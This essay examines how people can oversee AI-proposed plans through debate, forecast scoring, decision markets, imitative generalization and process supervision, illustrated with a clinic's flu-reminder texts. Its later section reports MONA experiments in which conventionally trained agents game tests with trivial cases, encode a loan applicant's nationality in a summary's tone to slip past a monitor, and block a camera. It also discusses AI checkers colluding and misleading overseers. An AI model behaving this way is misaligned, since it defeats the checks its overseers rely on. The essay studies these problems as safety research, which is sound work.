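His argument also covers *all* the results of a plan, which is more than a judge usually needs. The clinic wants to know about uptake and to be reasonably sure that nothing terrible will happen. The second question is harder to split, because no list of possible harms is ever complete. Debate relies on Bob to look for harms. If he is as capable as Alice and gains by finding one, his failure to do so is some evidence that the plan is safe.

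Yudkowsky expects this to break down once AIs are advanced enough to make deals with each other, since a checker could approve a dangerous design in return for a share of the proceeds. Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, replies that developers don't have to rely on what the AIs would prefer, because training can select for whichever AI raises compelling objections to the other's proposals. Even if that works, many of Bob's objections will also be forecasts. If he says that texts at 6:40 will annoy patients into leaving the practice, the judge has to decide whether to believe him.

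### Predictions that come without reasons

Some forecasts are hard to defend even when they are correct and everyone is honest. The practice manager who has run reminder campaigns for ten years may not be able to give a short chain of reasons for hers. Buhl and colleagues think research taste may be similar. They suspect that turning such knowledge into deductive argument might take enormous argument trees, which would slow training. But they worry more about false claims that can be argued well than about true ones that can't.

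Flint's *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* describes a world that has invented machine learning but not Newtonian mechanics. People there train a model on a few hundred days of observations, and it accurately predicts the positions of the planets many days ahead. Anyone can check a prediction by looking at the sky on the right night. But in a debate held before that night, neither side could appeal to the law of gravitation, because nobody would have formulated it, and the best argument would be that the model had been right before.

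Christiano calls the general problem inaccessible information. He defines information as accessible if people can check it directly, or if a model trained on things they can check then reports it correctly. All other information is inaccessible. For instance, what Alice will say next is accessible, but what she is thinking is not, even if a model uses some representation of her thoughts to predict her words.

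People can check some forecasts but not others. They can check a prediction about tomorrow by waiting a day. A model trained on such predictions might also be right about next year, but Christiano doesn't know whether anyone could rely on that. People can't check claims about conditions that nobody can create. For example, once the clinic has texted everyone, nobody can observe what this autumn's uptake would have been without the texts.

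Developers can't solve the problem just by rewarding a model for plausible and consistent answers about things they can't check, because the model could earn the same reward by working out which answer would please them most. The same thing happens in prover-estimator debate when Bob learns to predict the judge's verdict instead of the patients' behavior.

Ignoring inaccessible information would also do harm. Christiano compares it to running a company entirely on experiments with easily measured results. The company would use up its customers' goodwill and let its code become unmaintainable, because the experiments wouldn't measure either problem. He helped devise both debate and amplification, but in 2020 he thought neither was likely to be a complete solution, mostly for these reasons. He still considered amplification the best concrete strategy available.

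A judge who can't follow the practice manager's reasons can still check how her earlier predictions turned out, even though the judge can't check this autumn's uptake. But the judge then has to decide whether the new case is like the old ones. Her record from ten years of ordinary reminders might be little help in judging her forecast for the text at 6:40, just as the planetary model's record would be little help with a newly discovered comet.

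*Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* (2023) questions whether reasoning splits into small pieces at all. The reviewer thinks factored cognition is modeled on formal proof, because people can check a proof line by line. Most reasoning involves doing experiments, building models to explain the results and using those models to decide what to do next. To follow a complicated informal argument, you may have to learn a new model first, and the reviewer thinks you can't learn one from a small piece of the argument. Someone given fifteen minutes and one page from the middle of an economics textbook would have roughly the same problem.

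This problem is more serious for factored cognition, where each person sees only one sub-question, than for debate, where the judge reads the whole exchange. Either method could use judges who know the field, but that wouldn't help if the AI's concepts were new to everyone. In a comment on the review, Yudkowsky says that humanity should "back off and augment", meaning that people should make themselves more intelligent before going further with AI. His proposal is at least consistent with the problem if human judgment is what limits oversight.

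### Tasks where human judgment is systematically flawed

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) examine a forecast that AI developers may have to make repeatedly: whether their next AI agent will be scheming, or covertly pursuing a hidden goal. They assume that existing agents do much of the research behind this forecast and aren't trying to sabotage it. The research should produce a calibrated probability. Releasing the new agent to see what it does would be unsafe, so researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge how much these reveal.

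Bowkis and colleagues call this a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task. A task is fuzzy if it has no clear criteria for success, which is often harmless. Most people reliably recognize a picture of a bus, though they would struggle to define what makes it one. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise if human judgment about it is also systematically flawed. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely believed that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether, despite a lack of evidence for it. Asking more physicists in 1880 would not have corrected the error. They changed their minds only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. Developers who are too optimistic about an agent might release it before similar evidence corrects them.

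Splitting the task still leaves some fuzzy pieces. One of the paper's examples is how relevant an experiment is to the new agent when researchers ran it on a different model that they had deliberately built to misbehave. Experts could reasonably disagree about that, much as they might disagree about whether a trial from 2013 applies to a clinic today. According to Bowkis and colleagues, current oversight methods assume that a single human can judge each piece clearly and correctly.

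Even if every piece is right, people can combine them wrongly. Ten research papers might each suggest that the new agent is safe, but if they all assume the same theory of how AI agents behave, they could all be wrong together, just as one port strike could delay every delivery to the building project. Prover-estimator debate partly handles this, since Bob has to say how likely the subclaims are to be true together. But Bowkis and colleagues don't think any existing method handles the problem satisfactorily.

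They also expect AI research to contain errors that are harder to find than those in human research. Training on human approval tends to remove only the mistakes that reviewers notice. AI may also make mistakes that humans would be unlikely to make, and so unlikely to look for. For example, an agent might reveal to a model that it is being tested by naming a file "scheming_test.py".

Bowkis and colleagues still think decomposition is useful as long as people judge the pieces more reliably than the whole, but they call it an open question how far this holds for alignment research. They propose testing it by giving non-experts a task that experts can grade and seeing whether a particular method of oversight improves the non-experts' answers. Researchers could also use finished research projects whose results the AI hasn't seen.

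Pieces that are easier to judge might not be enough, though. Suppose judges recognize a sound plan 60% of the time when they consider it as a whole, and judge each of its five pieces correctly 85% of the time. If they approve the plan only when they accept all five pieces, and their errors are independent, they will approve a sound plan 44% of the time. They would be much better at rejecting bad plans, so whether the split is an improvement depends on whether it is worse to reject a sound plan or approve a bad one.

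### Whether judging a plan is easier than making one

Christiano calls Yudkowsky's claim that humans couldn't verify an AI's most important proposals "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He thinks experience in research and development shows that verifying a solution is much easier than producing one in virtually every domain. Leike (2022), in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, also thinks evaluation is easier than generation, including in alignment research.

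Christiano and Leike have very different plans from Yudkowsky's. Christiano thinks the idea of a pivotal act is misguided. He expects AI to reduce the danger through many smaller contributions, such as advancing alignment research and demonstrating convincingly what an unaligned AI could do. Leike wants to align a system that is just capable enough to make more progress on alignment than people can. Researchers can criticize a proposed alignment technique, try it on weaker models and discard it if it fails, which they can't do with a swarm of nanomachines.

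So both sides could be right about their own examples. But research and development gives less reassurance about forecast leaves than it seems to, because so much of the verification happens after someone has tried the idea. Engineers build prototypes and drug companies run trials, but a judge in a debate has to rule on the forecast before any such test. Anyone could come up with the idea of texting patients in a minute or so, whereas estimating the effect took 156 practices and a whole flu season, so evaluation was far harder than generation in this case. Even then, the estimate was imprecise. Evaluating a proof is much easier because everything the judge needs is already on the page.

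Christiano accepts that verification can fail. He says an AI might tamper with its sensors in ways that humans couldn't recognize, however long they examined its proposed actions. He also says that many bad actions have no consequences people could recognize for years, and by then the world may be too complex for them to tell whether the outcome is good. He adds that his main hopes for alignment don't depend on verification being easy.

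The difficulty arises even if the AI is not working against its overseers. Bowkis and colleagues assume that it isn't, and Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) also begins with the evaluation problems that arise when AIs are not actively adversarial.

*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* collects the anonymous views of eight researchers on Yudkowsky's list. They mostly agreed that people can't foresee all of a powerful AI's options. They were much more divided over his claim that no plan humans can check would be powerful enough. Both researchers who commented on that claim rejected it. One argued that verification is easier than generation, and the other objected to how Yudkowsky frames pivotal acts. The group was small, and some of them were responding to one-sentence summaries, but it seems possible to accept most of his premises without his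 conclusion.

One of the eight mostly agreed that people can't evaluate consequences directly from an AI's outputs, and suggested they might evaluate its reasoning instead. That could work for the air conditioner, because a debater can explain and demonstrate why the air comes out cold. It would help less with the practice manager, who may be right about her patients but have no reasoning to show.

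## The view that forecasts should be scored instead of judged

A practice manager who can't explain her forecasts would probably lose a debate about them, but she could still win a forecasting tournament. Entrants give only a probability, which the organizers score once the outcome is known. On the third view, developers should treat forecast leaves the same way. Nobody has to settle a forecast in advance if the forecaster, human or AI, has a good measured record.

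In the clinic's plan, the judge would still look up the phone numbers and decide whether 18 extra vaccinations are worth the staff time, but wouldn't rule on whether the text will raise uptake. The forecaster would supply a probability, say 60%, and whoever handles the next level of the plan would use that number. If anyone doubted it, the judge could look up how often the forecaster's earlier 60% forecasts came true.

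Scoring would also change what AI systems learn in training. A forecaster rewarded for matching outcomes would learn to predict what happens to the patients, whereas the estimator in a debate learns to predict the judge's rulings.

### The Brier score

The most common measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability, written as a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses the Brier score to compare 70 AI forecasters.

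Suppose an event really has a 70% chance of happening.

| Stated probability | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

A forecaster who believes the probability is 70% gets the best average score by answering 70%. Any other answer adds the square of its distance from 70% to the average penalty, so answering 50% or 90% adds 0.04. A scoring rule is called proper if stating your real probability gives you the best expected score.

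The squaring matters because without it forecasters would learn to exaggerate. If the organizers scored the plain distance between forecast and outcome, then on events that happen 70% of the time, someone who said 70% would average 0.42 and someone who said 100% would average 0.30, which is the better score. Even a proper rule can fail if only the top scorer gets a prize, because a forecaster who exaggerates might get lucky and finish first. Developers who test many models and keep only the winner could run into the same problem.

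### Why calibration is not enough

Calibration means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. A forecaster can be well calibrated without being very useful.

Suppose 100 people apply for passports and 80 get them in time. One forecaster gives every applicant an 80% chance. Her calibration is perfect, but her forecasts don't help identify which applicants can safely book a flight. Her colleague has noticed who paid for fast post, so he gives 80 applicants a 95% chance and the other 20 a 20% chance. Passports arrive in time for 76 of the first group and 4 of the second, so his calibration is perfect too. But his Brier score is 0.07 and hers is 0.16, where lower is better, because he separated the applicants who were likely to get their passports in time from those who weren't.

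Peng and colleagues therefore measure calibration separately, by sorting forecasts into ten bands and comparing the average forecast in each band with the share of those events that happened. They note that a forecaster can improve on this measure without improving their Brier score. Anyone choosing between plans needs a forecaster who can tell which plans are more likely to succeed, since one who gives every plan the same probability can't help them choose.

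Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) stress in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* that it takes many questions to tell a good forecaster from a slightly worse one. Even with 100 independent events that each have a 70% chance of happening, someone who says 60% every time has about a one in nine chance of getting a better Brier score than someone who says 70%.

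### How well AI systems forecast in 2026

The best AI systems have recently begun to forecast about as well as the best humans on the kinds of questions used in forecasting tournaments. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's research and other work, reports that the median member of the public fell from second place to 22nd in about a year on ForecastBench, a running comparison of AI and human forecasters. At that point, in October 2025, the best AI model still trailed superforecasters, the people with the best records in earlier tournaments, with a Brier score of 0.101 against their 0.081 (lower is better).

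By July 2026 that gap had mostly closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The institute's ForecastBench has two kinds of questions. Dataset questions are generated automatically from records such as share prices and economic statistics. Market questions come from forecasting sites and prediction markets, and more often concern one-off events. The top system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters overall and ranked above their median forecast on market questions. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, though by a smaller margin.

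The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and relies on a statistical adjustment to compare them with systems answering new questions. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that this compares AI systems with human performance at a single point in the past. The company has an obvious interest in the result, but the institute itself accepts that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time and planned to collect new human forecasts in fall 2026. Early rankings also change. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) describes four DeepMind models that ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary list in March, three of which had dropped below them by April.

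Metaculus compares humans and bots more directly by giving the same new questions to a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. The bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the humans did better.

| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically clear win for the humans? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
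| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The spring comparison used 99 questions that resolved between January and May, like "How many vehicles will Tesla deliver globally in Q1 2026?" The humans did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots tended to win by larger margins. The bots were ahead on questions with numerical answers and behind on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, though Metaculus warns that these groups are small. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer. A team of all 274 bots did far worse than the top ten, so adding more AI forecasters doesn't automatically help.

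In September, an AI also won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to the public, for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, compares results like this to exhibition matches. That seems fair, but the Metaculus team comparison is more rigorous and supports the same conclusion.

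Some of the other evidence is weaker. *AI forecasting in 2026* expresses skepticism about tests on past events, because information about the outcome can leak into a model's training or search results. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* describes a system that scored 71.0 in such a test, against 70.9 for the median superforecaster. Epoch AI explains that 100 on this scale is perfect and 50 is an uninformed guess, so both scores are well short of perfect.

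Bosse and colleagues provide further evidence of how much error remains. They used AI agents to write 1,499 questions about subjects such as regulation, court cases and hurricanes, all due to resolve between October and December 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a Brier score of 0.134 on them and OpenAI's GPT-5 had 0.149. Someone who gave every question a 29% chance, roughly the share that came true, would have scored about 0.21. The models did clearly better than that, but outcomes still often went against their forecasts.

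This is a strong case for using a scored forecaster rather than an ordinary judge's opinion. But it is based on tournament questions, and the clinic's forecast differs from those in several ways.

### From tournament questions to plans

Many tournament questions come with other people's forecasts attached. ForecastBench gives its forecasters the current market price for each market question, and *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compares their forecasts with that price. Of the 527 forecasters listed in August, 442 did worse than the price. None, including the superforecasters, did better by more than luck could explain across so many tests. Market prices are hard to beat, so this isn't a sign of incompetence. But a high score on market questions may partly measure how well a forecaster uses the price, and there is no market price for a general practice's flu reminders.

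The clinic's forecast is also conditional. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier and found them significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The institute's experts expected gradual improvement but thought the systems still trailed top superforecasters. Cassi disagrees about its own system. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 461* reports that the company is confident in its conditional forecasts and already sells them, but this is a vendor's opinion, not a test result.

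Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead the clinic, which wants to know what effect the texts have. Suppose it sends texts only in years when uptake is already falling. Uptake will then be low in the years with texts, and a forecaster who predicts this will score well, even if the texts help. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes a possible solution in which an AI makes separate forecasts for many combinations of circumstances and compares cases that differ only in the action. Nobody has shown how well this works. The institute is testing causal forecasts in a computer strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

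The time scale may also differ. Paal notes in *An assessment of methods to improve individual and institutional decision-making* that questions in the US intelligence tournament that identified the superforecasters typically settled within about 100 days. In an earlier study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, experts' forecasts more than five years ahead were close to random guesses. A Norwegian defense tournament is somewhat encouraging because its questions ran for an average of 521 days and its best forecasters did about as well as superforecasters had done with their initial forecasts. The time scale matters much less for the clinic's plan, which would resolve within a few months, than for a plan to reorganize a health service.

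Tetlock describes a trade-off between rigor and relevance. "Will uptake exceed 55% by January?" is easy to score. "Will patients trust the practice less?" might matter more, but somebody would have to turn it into a question with a clear answer, and that version might leave out what the clinic cared about.

Forecasters who do well elsewhere seem to do badly on some subjects. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of mathematics' famous Millennium Prize Problems that year. Some experts think the forecasters are making a single mistake about the speed of AI progress, which affects their answers to many correlated questions. These experts therefore see the underestimates as weak evidence of a deeper fault. But a plan can also depend on many correlated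 forecasts, and then a single mistake would affect all of them.

Relying on scores still requires human judgment, because someone has to decide whether a forecaster's record applies to the plan at hand. That decision is easier than judging the forecast itself when the plan is ordinary, but it may be no easier when the plan relies on something only the AI has noticed.

### Plans that nobody carries out

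Nobody can score the forecast for a plan that the clinic rejects. If a forecaster wrongly predicts that a good plan will fail, and the clinic rejects the plan because of that forecast, the forecaster is not penalized for the mistake.

Scoring forecasts can reward dishonesty when the forecasts determine which plan is carried out. In a decision market, people bet on how each plan would turn out. The organization carries out the plan with the best odds and refunds bets on the others. Suppose the clinic is choosing between texts and letters, and success means uptake above 55%. The market's forecast is a 60% chance of success for texts and 50% for letters. A trader knows that the forecast for texts is right but that letters have only a 20% chance. The clinic will pay her according to how much she improves the Brier score of the market's forecast for the plan it carries out.

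If she is honest, the clinic sends texts. The market's forecast for texts was already accurate, so she earns nothing, and nobody scores her forecast for letters. But she could instead say that texts have a 10% chance and letters 20%. If nobody corrects her in time, the clinic sends letters, which is the worse plan. Her forecast for letters is accurate, so the expected Brier score improves from 0.25 to 0.16 and she earns 0.09 on average.

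Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011) proved in *Decision Markets with Good Incentives* that traders have a strict incentive to be honest about every plan only if the organization chooses with some randomness, so that it might carry out any of them. The scores must also give more weight to a chosen plan that had a small chance of selection.

In the example, the clinic could choose the market's favorite nine times out of ten and the other plan one time in ten, and multiply the score by ten when it carries out the less likely plan. This weighting cancels out a plan's chance of selection, so the trader's expected reward depends equally on both forecasts. Honesty earns her 0.09 on average. Lying about texts lowers that by 0.25, so she now loses 0.16. Random choice also removes the problem of reminders sent only in bad years, because a random draw is unrelated to the trend in uptake.

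A clinic can accept picking letters one time in ten, but picking a plan that might cause a disaster that often would be reckless. The organization could lower the chance to one in a million, but it would then have to weight the score by a million, and almost every forecast of the plan would still go unscored. So the method helps least with the plans that people most want to rule out. Scoring alone gives an AI forecaster no reason to be honest about rejected plans, though this doesn't show that it will lie.

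### Failures too rare to score

Suppose a plan causes a serious failure in one of every 1,000 attempts on average. The chance of 3,000 independent attempts without a failure is 0.999 to the power 3,000, or about 5%. So if 3,000 attempts produce no failure, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. To show at the same confidence that it is below one in a million, we would need about 3 million attempts without a failure.

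Those attempts also have to be independent. Three thousand runs by copies of one AI system in the same month might all go well because a particular circumstance never arose. If it arises later, the copies could all fail together, so the runs count as far fewer than three thousand independent attempts.

The Brier score also barely penalizes errors about rare events. Someone who says a failure is impossible, when its real chance is one in 1,000, scores on average only one millionth of a point worse than someone who gives the real chance. The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, is harsher. It is based on the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened, so a forecaster who calls an event impossible receives an unlimited penalty if it occurs, but no penalty until then.

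Developers could instead score forecasts of smaller, more frequent failures, such as an AI agent exceeding its permissions in a test. That would give them a usable record sooner. But to use that record to learn about disasters, someone has to estimate how often a small failure would turn into a large one, and that estimate has no long record either.

### Choosing the plan with the best forecast

A forecaster can be right on average about a set of plans and still be too optimistic about the one that gets chosen. Suppose an AI system proposes ten reminder plans, each of which would raise uptake by exactly two points. The forecaster's errors average zero and have a standard deviation of one point, so about two thirds of its forecasts are within a point of the truth. On average, the highest forecast will be about 3.5 points with ten plans and about 5.2 with 1,000, but the clinic that chooses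 the plan with that forecast will still raise uptake by only two points.

Smith and Winkler (2006) call this the optimizer's curse. They propose moving each forecast towards the average for similar plans, and moving it further when the forecasts are less reliable. The plans in this example don't differ at all, so the right correction would bring every forecast back to two. A forecaster that had already made the right correction wouldn't overrate the winner. But calibration on tournament questions doesn't show that a forecaster can do this, because tournament organizers don't choose questions because their forecasts are the most optimistic.

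The problem is worse when some plans are unusual. Suppose ten of the 1,000 plans are so unusual that the standard deviation of the forecaster's errors on them is five points instead of one. If the errors follow a bell curve, the plan with the highest forecast will be one of those ten about 95% of the time. A search for the best plan will then mostly find the forecaster's largest errors, on the plans where its ordinary record is least relevant.

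The clinic could keep a separate record for the plans it chose. If those plans usually do worse than forecast, it could adjust later forecasts downwards. This works for annual reminders but not for a plan that someone can try only once.

### Checks that need no outcomes

A forecaster's probabilities for related questions have to be consistent with each other. Anyone can check whether they are on the day the forecaster makes them, even when they concern rejected plans or rare disasters.

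For example, the chance that uptake exceeds 55% and the chance that it doesn't must add up to 100%. The chance that it exceeds 60% can't be higher than the chance that it exceeds 55%. The chance that two steps both succeed must also be consistent with the chances of each, and in prover-estimator debate the estimator loses points when it isn't. If a check fails, at least one of the numbers is wrong, but the check doesn't show which.

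Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed checking a model's answers against each other to find mistakes when people can't tell whether an answer is correct (*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, 2023). They tested forecasts by asking the same question in different words and by asking about a series of dates, among other checks. GPT-4 sometimes predicted that a sports record would get worse over time, which is impossible because a record stands until someone beats it. They also found contradictions in a chess engine that plays far better than any human, so strong performance didn't guarantee consistency.

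Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measured the seriousness of a contradiction by how much money someone could make from it. Suppose a forecaster gives each of the two main parties a 60% chance of winning a presidential election. It should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the Democrats win, and the same for a Republican ticket. Anyone who sells it both tickets collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1. Paleka and colleagues automatically generated related questions and compared the size of the contradictions in the forecasts with the forecasters' later Brier scores. More consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

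So a developer can use the consistency checks to reject some bad forecasters without waiting for outcomes. But passing the checks is much weaker evidence about a forecaster's accuracy than failing them. A forecaster that gives 50% for every yes-or-no question passes the check that the chances of yes and no add up to 100%, and one that overestimates how well reminders work can pass every check. It might give a 90% chance that the staff will send the texts, an 80% chance that the texts will then work, and a 72% chance of both. If the texts really have a 40% chance of working once sent, the chance of both is 36%. Both sets of numbers are consistent, so only the patients' behavior could show which is right.

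## The view that the judge should be asked something other than a forecast

A judge who can't predict how 600 patients will respond to a text may still have sensible opinions about why people skip vaccinations, or about whether texting them is a reasonable next step. Two proposals rely on such opinions. In imitative generalization, the judge assesses a written account of how the world works, and in single-step approval, the judge says whether the AI's next action looks like a good idea.

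### Huskies on grass

Christiano proposed imitative generalization partly to address inaccessible information, which is knowledge a model may have but people can't check. Barnes later explained a simpler version with an example about dogs.

Developers have one set of photos labeled by breed and want labels for a new set. The people they hire know what a dog is but can't tell the breeds apart. Every husky in the labeled photos is on snow, but some in the new photos are on grass. A neural network trained on the labeled photos might learn that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, or it might learn that any picture with a lot of white in the bottom half shows a husky. Both rules fit the labeled photos equally well, but the rule about white pixels fails on photos of huskies on grass.

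People would pick the right rule without ever having heard of huskies, because they know that the name of a breed refers to the dog and not to the ground. Imitative generalization puts that knowledge to use:

1. A search program proposes written instructions for labeling the photos.
2. People say how plausible the instructions are in themselves. This is the prior.
3. Taking the instructions as given, people look at photos from the labeled set and say how probable each label is. This is the likelihood.
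4. Models learn to imitate both kinds of answer, so that the program can score far more instructions than people could read.
5. People use the best-scoring instructions to label some of the new photos, and a model learns to label the rest as they would.

If z stands for the instructions, x for a photo and y for its label, the program looks for the z with the highest value of

log prior(z) + Σ log likelihood(y given x and z)

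where the sum runs over all the labeled photos. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so this is Bayes' rule with people supplying the probabilities.

Developers normally train a network on old cases and hope that what it learned applies to new ones. In this approach, people work out how the old cases apply to the new ones, and the models only have to imitate people on questions drawn from the same pool as the ones people answered. Machine learning does that fairly reliably, at least on average, but a model could still give a disastrous answer so rarely that it never came up in training.

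### Scoring explanations of a reminder campaign

In the clinic's case, past reminder campaigns correspond to the labeled photos, and this autumn's campaign corresponds to the new one. A record of ten past campaigns might show whether each raised uptake by at least two points. One explanation of the results is that texts work on people who meant to have the vaccine but forgot. Another, which happens to fit the ten results better, is that texts work in practices with certain phone numbers.

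| | Forgetting | Phone numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Log prior | −2.3 | −9.2 |
| Probability of each past result | 80% | 95% |
| Log likelihood of all ten | −2.2 | −0.5 |
| Total | −4.5 | −9.7 |

The forgetting explanation is well ahead. If the phone-number explanation kept fitting this well, though, it would overtake forgetting at the 41st campaign, so enough evidence would overcome the judge's skepticism. An AI that had noticed a real but strange pattern in patients' behavior could get it accepted in the same way, if the record was long enough.

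The method can also correct some systematic errors. If judges expect reminders to work twice as well as they do, the search can add a warning to the instructions that tells judges to halve their first guess. Their answers will then fit the record better, so the new instructions will score higher. Debate has no such correction because it rewards whatever the judge accepts.

But suppose every successful campaign in the record took place in a winter when flu was in the news. The texts may work by reminding people who forget, which would help in any year, or they may only move people who are already worried, and so do nothing this autumn, when nobody is talking about flu. Both explanations fit the record, so the judge has to use a prior to choose between them. Choosing is a hard question about human behavior, much harder than whether snow is part of a dog, and the answer determines the forecast.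 If forgetting implies a rise of three points and worry implies none, a judge who puts 75% on forgetting has in effect forecast a rise of 2.25 points.

The written beliefs can include uncertainty, so the judge isn't forced to pick a winner. But nobody can check the 75% this autumn. People are also bad at assigning priors even to simple statements, which is a large part of why we need experiments. And a realistic set of beliefs would contain thousands of claims that bear on each other, and there is no agreed way to work out how plausible they are together.

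### Beliefs too long to read or too hard to put into words

The instructions might have to be as long as a library to compete with a network that has learned from millions of cases. Christiano therefore proposed returning to debate, with two models arguing about what to expect this autumn if everything in the instructions is true. They quote the passages that support them, so the judge reads only those passages. If the instructions are too long to write out, another model can produce any passage on request. The judge then relies on the debaters to find the passages that matter and to expose anything implausible in the parts nobody has read. A debater could presumably hide a bad assumption in those parts, as in any other long argument.

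Some knowledge is hard to put into words. It is easier to teach someone dog breeds with pictures than with descriptions, and nobody knows how to write down what a model has learned about protein folding. Barnes therefore considered replacing text with a neural network and notes on what its parts do. A blind person could then label dogs by reading which parts of the network had detected floppy ears or a fluffy coat. The notes might be wrong, since calling the snow detector a husky detector would fit the old photos just as well. But someone who saw that the network had identified a husky from snow alone, without detecting ears, a coat or a tail, could reject the notes as implausible.

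This works for dogs because people already know what ears and tails are. If the clinic's AI recommends texting at 6:40 in the morning because of an unnamed pattern in patients' behavior, there may be no honest note that a judge could assess. Christiano later came to think that the beliefs would have to look a lot like the weights of a neural network to compete with one. Barnes called the idea more a research proposal than an algorithm.

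### Supervising the process

The case for approving single steps starts from how people already judge plans they can't test. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold correctly in space because they understood its parts and the order in which the parts would deploy. They had no record of similar telescopes to rely on.

In a 2022 essay, Ought calls this supervising the process rather than outcomes. One of its examples is an AI that advises a business. Developers could train the AI on returns, so that it learns to recommend decisions that look good in hindsight. Or they could train it to imitate decisions that look good to a human supervisor before anyone acts on them, and give the supervisor AI tools for examining each decision thoroughly.

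Ought recommends process supervision for long-range forecasting and policy in particular, because outcomes there arrive too late to train on. A developer can collect any number of 30-minute results but very few 30-year ones. This is a good reason not to rely on scoring forecasts against outcomes, but a weaker reason to trust the supervisor, who hasn't seen any 30-year results either. Ought proposes breaking the long task into short ones that each make sense on their own, but when the task is a plan, the smallest claims are again forecasts.

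### Rewards that stop at the next step

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, give a different reason for judging steps before their outcomes are known, one that holds even if the overseer predicts those outcomes poorly. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, and most of its inventors work at Google DeepMind.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, training strengthens an action according to all the rewards that follow it. This teaches an AI agent to plan, but it can also teach tricks that take several steps. Farquhar and colleagues call it multi-step reward hacking when an agent earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that requires at least two steps, none of which is enough alone.

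A clinic could run into this without meaning to. Say it rewards an AI system for the percentage of registered at-risk patients vaccinated by January. In spring the system sends everyone a tedious health questionnaire. In summer it proposes taking 60 patients who didn't reply off the register, on the grounds that they have probably moved. If none of the 60 would have been vaccinated, uptake rises from 300 out of 600 (50%) to 300 out of 540 (about 56%) with no extra vaccinations. Both steps look routine, and ordinary training would reinforce both because of January's figure.

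MONA reinforces each action only according to its immediate reward plus an approval score, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves prospects for the rest of the task. January's figure is therefore not used to reward the earlier work on the questionnaire. The system might still learn the same two steps if the overseer approved of each, but training doesn't push it towards the combination, and nobody has to spot the trick. In a blog post on the work, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah describe the aim as agents whose long-term plans follow strategies that humans can predict.

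The paper supports this by proving that an agent under ordinary training has an incentive to control every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the next state, the immediate reward and the approval. The incentive to control the approval still gives a MONA agent a reason to mislead the overseer about the step being judged.

### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues built three environments, each with a trick the agents could use, and trained agents in each with ordinary reinforcement learning and with MONA. Both methods used the same supervision and differed only in how far back they carried rewards.

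| Task | Behavior after ordinary training | Behavior after MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write ten tests for a program, then write the program | Trivial tests, and code that passes them without solving the problem | More varied tests, and code that usually works |
| Summarize a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | Nationality hidden in the tone of the summary | Neutral summary, and a decision that doesn't depend on nationality |
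| Push one box into a hole while a camera watches | Camera blocked with one box, then both boxes pushed in | One box pushed in |

The first two tasks used versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. When the problem was to sort a list, the ordinarily trained model wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. It earned more measured reward than the MONA model but did worse on a separate set of good tests.

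The researchers designed the loan task so that the correct decision always matched the applicant's nationality and matched the applicant's finances 70% of the time. A correct decision scored 1 and a wrong one scored -1, so the best average score possible without using nationality was 0.7 minus 0.3, or 0.4. MONA reached roughly that score. Ordinary training exceeded it, although a monitor checked every summary for mentions of nationality. The model described the same facts more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, then used the tone to decide. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the ordinarily trained model's score fell sharply and the MONA model's hardly moved. The researchers once accidentally reversed the monitor's reward so that it favored mentions of nationality, and the ordinarily trained model still hid the information.

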